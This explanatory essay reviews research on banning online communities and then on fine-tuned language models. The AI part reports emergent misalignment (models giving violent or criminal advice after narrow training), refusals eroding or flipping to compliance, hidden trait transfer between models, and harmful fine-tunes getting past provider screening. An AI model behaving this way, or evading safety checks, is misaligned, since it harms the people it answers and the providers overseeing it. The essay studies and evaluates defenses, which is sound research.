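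The researchers counted everyone who had posted in each subreddit in its last six months and checked how many were still active anywhere on Reddit in the next six. They then counted how many people joined the corresponding Voat forums beyond the earlier trend, and treated them all as migrants. Finally, they used people with the same name on both sites to estimate what share of the migrants had also stayed on Reddit. The paper's figures lead to this breakdown:

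| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate (70,739 people) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 17% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 41% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit without joining Voat | 16% | 10% |

QAnon followers were eight times as likely to abandon Reddit for Voat. Monti and colleagues' estimate that 73% joined Voat is probably too high, because it includes people who had only read r/GreatAwakening or had heard of QAnon elsewhere, but divides by the number who had posted on r/GreatAwakening. The researchers could match only 1,341 usernames. The result also depends on which forums they counted. An earlier version of the paper covered one QAnon forum on Voat instead of two, and put the share who left Reddit for Voat at 20% instead of 32%.

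The break-even formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much more harmful the members who moved to Voat would have to become to cancel the ban's benefit. If we generously assume that members did no harm elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, and a share m of them moved, those who moved would have to become 1/m times as harmful as before. That is about 5.3 times for r/fatpeoplehate (1/0.19) and about 1.4 times for r/GreatAwakening (1/0.73).

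Among matched users, the share of toxic comments rose from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate and from 21% to 30% for r/GreatAwakening. People generally posted less on Voat than on Reddit, which reduced the total, but QAnon followers who left Reddit completely stayed almost as active as before. The 2015 ban of r/fatpeoplehate therefore very probably reduced toxic comments across the two sites. The 2018 ban of r/GreatAwakening may have reduced them too, but by a much smaller margin, which disappears if many of the people who stayed on Reddit took their hostility to other forums. Of the r/GreatAwakening members who stayed, 70% took part in r/The_Donald afterward, while only 6% of the remaining r/fatpeoplehate members took part in r/fatlogic.

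QAnon followers also kept more of their old connections. Monti and colleagues linked two people if they had commented on the same post, then checked how many of the links from Reddit reappeared on Voat. They found that 16.7% did for r/GreatAwakening and 9.4% for r/fatpeoplehate. When they shuffled who had commented on what, chance alone could explain the r/fatpeoplehate figure but not the r/GreatAwakening one. They suggest that a conspiracy theory gives people shared knowledge to study together and becomes part of how they see themselves, whereas mocking overweight people was a more casual pastime.

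This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because Voat had changed too. When r/fatpeoplehate's members arrived in 2015, it was a very small site with no active community, and their arrival crashed its servers. By 2018 it was larger and already had several QAnon forums. The group with stronger ties also had the better destination, so nobody can tell from these two cases how much each difference mattered.

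How much people talk about moving is a poor measure of how many move. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* measured both on Voat in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Activity in the r/fatpeoplehate forum rose from 180 posts and comments to 46,750, but the share that mentioned moving between platforms fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. The number of such messages rose from about 7 to about 260, but other messages increased much faster. Someone tracking only the share would conclude that migration was fading just as it peaked. For r/GreatAwakening, activity rose almost tenfold, and the share of messages about moderation and censorship also rose, from 0.4% to 1.3%.

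The shares are uncertain because one person classified all 609 messages in the sample, and a few doubtful judgments strongly affected the estimates. The paper also has no comparison group, so it can't establish that the bans caused the changes. Voat activity related to r/CringeAnarchy, another subreddit in the study, had started to rise before Reddit banned the subreddit. That activity went from 5 messages to 30 around the subreddit's quarantine, and from 369 to 2,048 around its ban. The quarantine numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the earlier finding that quarantines cause few organized departures.

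### What the arrivals did to Voat's ordinary forums

Voat also had forums for discussing games and sharing funny pictures. Any change in the behavior of people who used them also counts when adding up the effects of a ban. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) examined six such forums, which covered funny posts, gaming, technology, videos, pictures and animated images. Average toxicity rose from 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, then leveled off at about 0.25. Toxicity in the corresponding Reddit forums stayed fairly steady.

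The researchers divide this history into two phases. In the first, a "hostile takeover" from 2015 to 2018, newcomers mostly replied to one another and changed the forums by outnumbering the established users. The second, a "toxic equilibrium", began around the time of the r/GreatAwakening ban. QAnon followers mostly gathered in their own forums, so fewer people joined the general ones. Those who did talked to existing users more, but by then many of those users had arrived in the first phase. The forums were already hostile, and toxicity stopped rising.

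Newcomers rarely became central, which supports this account. Tomašević and colleagues called people hubs if they exchanged replies with as many others as the top 10% of existing users did. In most months fewer than 5% of newcomers were hubs, and the median was 3.3%. The researchers conclude that newcomers changed the forums from peripheral positions, without taking over influential ones.

This understates the newcomers' influence, because they made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. In a forum with 70 newcomers and 30 existing users, 3 of the existing users would be hubs by definition, and at the median rate 2.3 of the newcomers would be too. Newcomers would then make up more than 40% of the hubs, although each one has only a small chance of becoming a hub.

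The evidence that newcomers bypassed existing users has a similar weakness. It comes from an index,

(E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of reply links between newcomers and existing users, and I is the number of links within either group. The index fell from −0.35 after the 2015 ban to −0.66 in August 2018, when about 83 in every 100 links were within a group. It then rose to about zero by mid-2019. But the index also depends on the sizes of the groups. If newcomers account for a share p of the activity and everyone picks partners at random, it equals

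−(1 − 2p)²

which is −0.36 when p is 0.8 and −0.64 when p is 0.9. A forum full of newcomers will therefore seem divided even if nobody avoids anybody.

The researchers also reclassified all earlier arrivals as existing users at each major ban, which would push the index toward zero by making the groups more equal. When they instead defined newcomers as people active for less than six months, the average moved only from −0.21 before the r/GreatAwakening ban to −0.08 after it. The change of phase is probably real, but smaller than it first appears.

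A more basic problem is that the researchers could not follow individuals from Reddit, so they used everyone who arrived after a ban as a proxy for migrants. A person who joined the gaming forum in October 2016, sixteen months after the r/fatpeoplehate ban, counts as part of that wave even if they had never heard of the ban. Voat's reputation for tolerating abuse would have attracted hostile people and put off others even without the bans. The number of sustained existing users also fell from about 800 to 200. If the polite ones left first, average hostility would rise without anyone's behavior changing.

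The timing does not establish the cause either. The month in which each forum's toxicity trend changed most ranged from February 2015, four months before the first ban, to March 2020. Tomašević and colleagues accept that their results are descriptive. A large influx from Reddit is still a likely cause. The six Reddit forums had about 158 times as much activity as their Voat counterparts, so a tiny fraction of Reddit's users could overwhelm Voat.

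This supports the prediction that established communities will absorb a few arrivals but not many, though Voat's technology forum was an exception. It was hardly more toxic than Reddit's, at 0.136 compared with 0.133, while Voat's forum for funny posts scored 0.229 compared with 0.127 for Reddit's. Both Voat forums had the same permissive host and went through the same waves of arrivals. Perhaps people are less abusive when they have a definite subject to discuss, or perhaps the most hostile arrivals preferred the forum for funny posts.

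### Harm that returned to Reddit

Some members of banned communities joined a new site but kept using Reddit. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) studied these users in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*. They found 1,016 from r/The_Donald, 286 from r/Incels, and 176 from r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender women whose members moved to ovarit.com. They matched each person with a member of the same subreddit who had behaved similarly before the ban and then posted only on Reddit. They compared the two groups using a difference-in-differences analysis of the 18 weeks before the ban and the 18 weeks after it.

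People who used both sites became more toxic on Reddit than matched users did. Their average increase was larger by 23% for r/The_Donald, 20% for r/Incels, and 41% for r/GenderCritical. Former r/The_Donald members on both sites also went from making about 9% of their Reddit posts in similar subreddits to 19%, and their toxicity rose by about 2% a week relative to that of matched users.

The gap started to grow faster after about eight weeks. Of these people, 84% first posted on the fringe site between weeks 8 and 12, so their behavior on Reddit changed most at about the time they joined. People who did more of their posting on the fringe site were more toxic on Reddit. The printed size of this effect, 3.6 points of toxicity for each extra 1% of activity, isn't credible because it would soon take a person past the top of a 100-point scale, but the direction fits the other results. Together,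 these results are the strongest evidence that harm can return to the platform that issued a ban.

Russo and colleagues, however, found no clear weekly divergence in toxicity among r/Incels members, who still had r/Braincels on Reddit. r/GenderCritical members who used both sites also did not spend a growing share of their time in similar subreddits. The researchers think this is because Reddit had closed many of those subreddits on the same day, leaving members with few places to regroup.

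The study's method removes fixed differences between people, such as a bad temper, but someone who becomes angrier during the study may join a fringe site and start insulting people on Reddit because of that anger. For r/The_Donald, the last weeks of the study also overlapped with the George Floyd protests, which could have affected its most politically engaged members more than the others. The protests can't explain the increases in the other two communities, because Reddit banned them at different times.

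Rajadesingan and colleagues found no such carryover between subreddits, but they followed newcomers for only a month. Here the gap widened mainly after two months, and the new habits came from a site with few limits, so both results may be right.

The effect on Reddit as a whole was probably small. The 1,016 people from r/The_Donald were 1.7% of the members the researchers started with, though others must have used different names. Studies of members' behavior on Reddit include such people in their averages, so the modest improvements they found after the June 2020 bans are net of any harm that came back.

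### Cutting off a whole site

Reddit can close subreddits because they are part of its site. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass transgender people, autistic people and others, has its own site, but it still needs other companies to carry its traffic, register its addresses, and protect it from attacks meant to overload it. Any of these companies can act as an outside check by refusing service. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal also refused service in 2016, without any visible effect on the forum's activity.

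A much larger attempt followed in 2022, after a member's false report sent armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. As Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) describe in *No Easy Way Out*, she started a public campaign, and on September 3 Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from attacks. A Russian replacement dropped it two days later. Several of the world's roughly 15 largest network operators later blocked its traffic. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another in October. Its owner restored it each time, eventually using a hosting company he had founded.

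At the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic were about half their earlier levels. There was no comparison group, but the drops in activity matched the timing of the outages so closely that another cause seems unlikely. Some discussion moved to the forum's Telegram channels while it was down, and on some days the combined number of messages was higher than before the campaign. People soon returned once the forum was back online. Vu and colleagues found no significant increase in activity at Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival.

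Although posts fell by half, harassment may not have, because about 87% of casual users left but half of the core members stayed. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first few weeks. Meanwhile, the campaign had faded within weeks, from nearly 900 tweets a day at its peak to almost none. Vu and colleagues think cutting off services is unlikely to work well unless authorities can also arrest or otherwise deter the people who run a site, who have backups and a strong reason to keep trying.

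Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline until February 25. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing records from panels of people who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. The records covered Parler and ten other fringe sites, and included people who read without posting. The researchers compared 344 Parler users with similar people who had used the other sites.

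On an average day during the shutdown, the share of Parler users who visited Parler fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones, relative to the comparison group. The share who visited other fringe sites rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. The share who visited any fringe site, including Parler, did not change significantly. The rise could be an underestimate if arrivals from Parler made the other sites livelier and so led the comparison users to visit them more too.

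This comes closer than any of the Reddit studies to measuring a total across platforms, but it counts only visits, and a person who moves from Parler to another site may see worse or better material there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also caution that shutting down a whole platform during unusual political unrest may differ from closing a single community.

### Why some groups regrouped

No study measured the whole sum, and some measured activity where the sum calls for harm.

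| Case | Inside the restricted community or site | Elsewhere on the original platform | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald and r/Incels | Activity and toxicity | Not measured | One new site each |
| r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening | Activity and toxicity | Which forums members joined | Migrants on Voat |
| Voat's general forums | Not measured | Toxicity in the six matching Reddit forums | Toxicity among everyone in six forums |
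| People on both Reddit and a fringe site | Not measured | Toxicity and choice of forums | When people joined and how much they posted |
| Kiwi Farms | Activity | Does not apply | Telegram and one rival |
| Parler | Visits | Does not apply | Visits to ten fringe sites |

In these cases, cohesion seems to matter most in determining who makes the effort to keep a group going after a restriction. QAnon followers rebuilt some of their old connections on Voat, while r/fatpeoplehate's members mostly stayed on Reddit and found other things to do. At Kiwi Farms, core members were much more likely than casual ones to put up with weeks of outages.

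Banned communities move more easily when the destination already exists. Parler's users could open Gab or Rumble the same day, and their total use of fringe sites hardly changed. r/The_Donald and r/Incels had to move to new sites of their own and lost more than half of their daily posts. But an existing alternative isn't always enough. When Kiwi Farms was disrupted, its members preferred to wait for it to return rather than move to Lolcow Farm, and the owner of Kiwi Farms kept telling them on Telegram where to find it.

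A group that moves to a small site may dwindle because the site has fewer readers and recruits to offer. But the group can also overwhelm a small site more easily, as seems to have happened in most of Voat's general forums. Researchers therefore give different advice about when to ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who studied the two Reddit communities, recommend banning a harmful community early, before it has enough members to sustain its own site. Tomašević and colleagues warn that a ban may do more damage to ordinary forums elsewhere if the alternative platforms are still small and have no separate place for the group. An early ban means fewer people migrate, but they may end up in forums whose existing users have no connection to them.

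## Experiments on whether a customized model's changes stay local

People who joined hostile political subreddits mostly kept behaving as usual in other ones, at least for a month. A customized model's behavior might carry over more between contexts. Training a model to be crude in one kind of conversation could also change how it behaves in others. The change could then reach other groups if they train their own models on its output or build on its weights. Researchers can test these possibilities more cleanly than they can test the effects of a ban, because they can train two copies of one model on examples that differ in a single respect instead of guessing what would have happened otherwise.

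### Refusals that weaken by accident

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that training a model on a very small set of harmful examples could remove its safety behavior, and that training on harmless data for an ordinary task could also weaken its refusals. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), who summarize this work in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, point out that the damage is easy to miss because the model still does the customer's task well, which is usually what the customer checks. One plausible reason for the damage is that nearly every example in an ordinary training set shows the model doing what someone asked, so the training doesn't reward it for continuing to refuse.

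Training a model to comply with harmful requests does not seem to erase its internal distinction between harmful and harmless ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained three small models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Using only the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could then tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the same models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test.

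The loss also spread from one subject to another. When Tian and colleagues trained a coding model on general harmful instructions, it complied with 92% to 98% of requests for malicious code on three tests, more than versions trained on harmful code. A group that trains a model to talk more freely about violence might therefore also get one that writes malware on request. But the training set contained only harmful examples, and the researchers made this comparison on only one model, with about 7 billion parameters.

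### From insecure code to violent advice

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads it to give harmful answers to innocent questions about other topics. This differs from a loss of refusals, which leads a model to help with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. When asked how to make money quickly, for example, the model might suggest violence.

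*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this happened 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterward because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide. The control matters more than either rate. A copy of the model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from the flaws in the code rather than from learning to write code.

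Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same pattern well beyond programming. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write thousands of questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the wrong answers in any field became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct answers did not. One model trained only on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank when a user needed money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data.

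Even inoffensive training data can produce misaligned answers on other subjects. One such dataset, used in later experiments, consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists scatological answers among the other triggers researchers have reported, and the comedy forum's insults would fit on that list.

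Some less-quoted results from Wang and colleagues are more reassuring for the forum. When they trained models on text written naturally by people, instead of answers generated by a model on request, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. When they mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the result depended on the proportion of wrong answers. A real group's data would usually be written by people and include both good and bad material, so the most dramatic experiments probably overstate its risk.

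### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues think that training on bad answers strengthens a character the model could already imitate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognize. They ranked the features by how much each had risen after training on wrong answers, then artificially raised or lowered the top ones. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", stood out. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some other features weaken in misaligned models, and that restoring certain of them also improves behavior.

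On this account a local norm is hard to keep local because the model learns what sort of character gives such answers, and the character has opinions about everything. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. They argue that misbehavior spreads from the training data in a more ordinary way and fades with distance. They measured the distance of a new question from the training data as

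distance = 1 − cos(q, c)

where q is the original model's internal representation of the question, c is the average representation of the training questions, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. The researchers tried 822 questions in each of 12 combinations of model and training set. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the trained model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Among the original models the correlation was only −0.07.

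The figure of −0.73 is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which smooths out most of the noise, and reported whichever layer of each model gave the best result. Their experiment on format is more persuasive. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, so the content stayed the same but the examples no longer resembled ordinary conversation. Across the datasets they rewrote this way, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

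Li and colleagues also compared trained models with models given only a system prompt telling them to be evil. In the prompted models, the average correlation between distance and bad behavior was close to zero, which they take as evidence against the idea of a general evil character. But that average hides opposite correlations in individual models, including −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another. The two explanations may also be compatible, since a model could learn a character and still express it mostly in situations that resemble the ones it trained on.

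If distance matters, how far a change spreads depends partly on the subject a group chooses. Insults between friends are close to everyday chat, so a forum that trains a model on them should change its behavior more broadly than training on specialized, insecure code would, even though the code may sound more dangerous.

### Replications on newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment in May 2026 and found the effect again in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23 percentage points. They then trained 12 open-weight models, each twice with different random starting conditions, and compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson that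 found misalignment rates well under 1% in open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect superficial properties of the data.

Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study score significantly worse on its misalignment test. Some of this is the trained behavior showing up again, because the test includes questions about people's safety. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test, which is harder to explain that way.

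Domingues and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of overlap in a larger comparison published in November 2026. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same questions with good answers. They looked for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and abuse, and scored each change as

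Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behavior before training and r′ is the rate after it. Dividing by 1 − r expresses the change as a share of the room left to get worse. If a model deceived people in 60% of its test answers before training and 77% afterward, for example, the score is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

The averages were 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The controls stayed near zero, so ordinary training on the same questions can't explain the increases. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which may mean that developers have become better at making good behavior persist. But Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. Only 16 of its 64 layers use the standard attention mechanism, and the adapters they trained left much of the other 48 unchanged. A different training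 method might have changed the model more. Despite its low average, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.43 for deception.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, whereas Domingues and colleagues later found no clear relationship with model size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier pattern depended mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Three models in the earlier study gave different answers on their first and second runs, so some of the later rankings could easily change if the study were repeated.

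### Attempts to keep the change narrow

Stopping training early can sometimes give a group the unusual behavior it wants without side effects. In five of the seven code runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop early enough to avoid it after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. However, they called a model safe when its answers did not differ significantly from those of the secure-code copy, and a test of 720 answers could miss a small increase in misalignment. Stopping early also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the model had learned even half the task.

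In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were less successful. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of a model that had learned its task equally well without the broad change.

Wang and colleagues reported that further training on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the model ties the bad behavior to that instruction. All three reduced misalignment overall, but each could leave a model that passed the usual tests and then misbehaved as badly as an untreated one when a conversation contained certain cues.

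The behavior appears in one context and not in others, which is partly what a group with a local norm wants, but nobody chose the context. Dubiński and colleagues found that the cues can be hard to predict, so a forum's model might behave well in every test its moderators think of and badly when a visitor happens to use a phrase that triggers the behavior.

### From one model to another

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the version described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers give one model, the teacher, an obsession with cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student then shows an unusual liking for cats. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass between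 models in the same way, and a moderator reading the numbers would find nothing to remove.

The effect depends on shared ancestry. Cloud and colleagues found it when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally not when they came from different ones. A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's training then moves its weights by a small amount d. Its answers to any set of questions change by roughly Jd, where J is a table describing how the answers respond to each weight. If the student takes one small step toward imitating those answers, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

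dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the questions were about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different too, and the guarantee would disappear. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so this shows only why the effect is possible.

Thousands of the models that groups customize are built from the same few base models. If one forum publishes its chatbot's conversations and another forum trains its own chatbot on them, both chatbots may well have started from the same model.

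*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* nonetheless calls the channel fragile. Transmission was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when the experimenters retrained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on context, since a student trained with a standard system prompt did not show the trait when the prompt was missing. These limits are only partly reassuring, because most small groups can afford to train only adapters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that related traits tend to transfer in clusters, so a student may pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's trait itself.

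Merging is a more direct route. People combine models that share a base by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × model A + λ × model B

With λ at 0.3, the result is 70% model A and 30% model B. Several repair methods rely on this kind of mixing. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one that merges a fine-tuned model with a safe one to recover refusals while keeping the customer's task. Tian and colleagues describe another, SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers. Mixing can just as easily make a safe model less safe. A hobbyist who likes an unsafe model's style can mix that model into a safe one, and has no particular reason to check how the refusals changed.

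The share of behavior that survives need not match the share of weights, because a model's answers do not change in proportion to its weights. A related experiment by Li and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such changes simply add and subtract. They extracted the pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own pattern instead cut them to 1.3%.

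### Defenses for companies that sell fine-tuning

A provider that trains a model on a customer's data may not recognize every harmful example. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmful customizations can pass the checks on OpenAI's service. Since the provider can also change how the model is trained, researchers have looked for training methods that teach the model the customer's task and preserve its refusals, whatever the data contain.

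Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, developed one called Safety Bottleneck Regularization, or SBR. Before training, the provider runs eight harmful requests through the safe model and records its final internal state for each, just before it chooses the first word of a refusal. During training, the provider minimizes

task error + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h₀(x) is the recorded state for request x, h(x) is the current one, and λ sets how much weight the refusals get. The model is free to change as long as it still arrives at the same point when it sees those requests.

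The researchers tested SBR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using data that was 10% harmful. They compared it with Vaccine and Booster, which strengthen a model before the customer trains it, and with Lisa and DeepAlign, which restrict the customer's training. The figures are averages over four tasks.

| Defense | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 73.3 |
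| Booster | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7% | 78.2 |

SBR reduces accuracy slightly when the provider demands more safety, but otherwise appears not to affect it. On one task, raising the safety setting λ from 50 to 200 reduced harmful answers from 5.8% to 4.1% and accuracy from 94.2% to 92.9%. SBR does not protect against users who trick a finished model with prompts, and it can only preserve refusals the model already had.

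Tian and colleagues worried instead that a model may begin to refuse and then comply. Among 32 requests where a model trained on harmful data was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, it went on to produce harmful content in 22. Their defense, SafeHold, keeps the probabilities for the first word close to the original model's and also trains on complete refusals. Compared with undefended training, it cut compliance with harmful requests by 72 percentage points and raised the score on a standard coding test by 10 points. The coding gain is a little misleading because training on harmful data may have damaged the undefended model's coding, so an honest customer should not expect SafeHold to improve a model's coding.

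In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead discourage changes in the parts of a model that respond differently to harmful answers than to refusals. They report harmful scores 5 to 11 points below those of six rival defenses, with similar accuracy on the customer's task.

Each new paper seems to find that earlier defenses fail, often because the model is trained for longer. Vaccine and Booster are applied before the customer's data arrive, so they cannot be adjusted if the customer trains for longer than their designers expected. An honest customer has good reason to train longer. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger training sets improved accuracy on a mathematics task but made the model less safe when the harmful share stayed at 20%. The additional steps that teach the task also train the model further on the harmful examples.

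Lu and colleagues found that a more basic reason is the number of weights. When a defense limited how far the weights could move from the safe model, the share of harmful answers still rose from 8% at step 60 to 73% at step 600, while the distance barely changed. A great many models lie within any given distance of the safe one, and with enough steps training reached a harmful one. Limiting how far the internal representations could move failed in the same way. Lu and colleagues chose the final layer because everything the model writes passes through it.

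Some of the apparent failures also arise because papers test rival defenses in their own setups. When 10% of the training data was harmful, models defended with Lisa gave harmful answers 52.5% of the time in one of Lu and colleagues' tests and 14.8% in one by Liu and colleagues. Undefended models also did much worse in the first study, at 67.8% compared with 27.6%, so its training was evidently harsher. The same thing may already have happened to SBR. SafeHold beat five earlier defenses, apparently including SBR, by at least 24 points in tests designed by SafeHold's own inventors.

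In tests by Akram and colleagues, which version did best depended on the measure of success. Combining Vaccine with Booster produced the least harmful content, but Booster alone kept the most refusals, at five out of ten prompts (50%). They ran each version once.

### What happens when real groups are involved

Most of the defenses were tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial ones. They may work better or worse on larger models, given the disagreement over emergent misalignment. A larger gap is that the experiments don't include real users. Researchers ask a fixed list of questions and count the bad answers, but the harm a group causes also depends on how many people talk to its model and what they do with the answers. As a hypothetical example, if a forum's model gives dangerous answers in 6% of 500 conversations a month and a popular model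 does so in 0.1% of a million, the forum's model produces 30 such conversations while the popular one produces 1,000.

Laboratory tests also leave out how people would react to the model. The comedy forum's moderators might notice that their chatbot had begun giving cruel answers to sincere questions and go back to the old version the same day. Or they might decide that the cruelty was funny and train the next version on the answers members liked best. Reddit's volunteers did much to contain the people displaced from r/fatpeoplehate, but a laboratory test has no one in that role and no newcomers who learn from the model how the forum expects them to talk.

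These experiments also cannot measure displacement. If a defense drives some customers to open-weight models, the provider's figures will exclude the harm they do with those models, just as Reddit's figures exclude what banned members do on other sites.

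## What providers did about customized models

Most of the defenses in those experiments work during training. A provider that keeps a customized model on its own machines can also act before training, for example by rejecting the data, and afterward, for example by testing the model, monitoring how people use it, and closing the customer's account.

### From the training file to the closed account

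OpenAI and Microsoft both screen training data. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quoted the error message they received when OpenAI rejected their file. It gave two possible reasons. Either too many of the examples broke OpenAI's policies, or the file was an attempt to make a model that would break them. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. The rejection may have been a mistake, but the second reason could apply even if every example looked harmless on its own, so the tool's results don't show whether OpenAI was right to reject the file.

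Microsoft tells customers which kinds of harm, such as hate or self-harm, caused a job to fail, and doesn't charge them for it. This is fair to a customer who made a mistake, but it also tells a dishonest customer what to disguise.

OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including threats, hate based on characteristics such as race or religion, advice on illicit acts, and sexual content. Harassment counts only if it also involves violence or serious harm. OpenAI's definitions class hateful content about chess players as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group. A model that the comedy forum had trained to insult chess players could therefore pass, as long as it did not threaten them. The test permits the forum's local norm, but it can't show whether members will later aim the insults at someone who never joined.

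The test can also give the wrong result. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described a model for planning data analysis that had passed before but failed when retrained with the same data and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was probably OpenAI's. Such complaints reveal only harmless models that fail, because customers have no reason to report harmful ones that pass.

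Providers can keep testing a model after its release. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says the company continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a more detailed procedure for GPT-5 and later models, in which the company classifies requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it keeps sending them, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide lists only versions of GPT-4.1, so this procedure mainly concerns groups that customize newer models with instructions.

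OpenAI can also block a single person within an organization, but only if the organization labels each request with a code for the person who sent it. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. Suppose one member of a 1,000-member forum keeps asking its chatbot how to make a toxin. If the forum sends codes, OpenAI can block just that member. Otherwise, it can only warn or cut off the whole forum. A blocked member can return under a new code by opening another forum account, so OpenAI asks its customers to prevent this.

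### What the enforcement figures count

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans.

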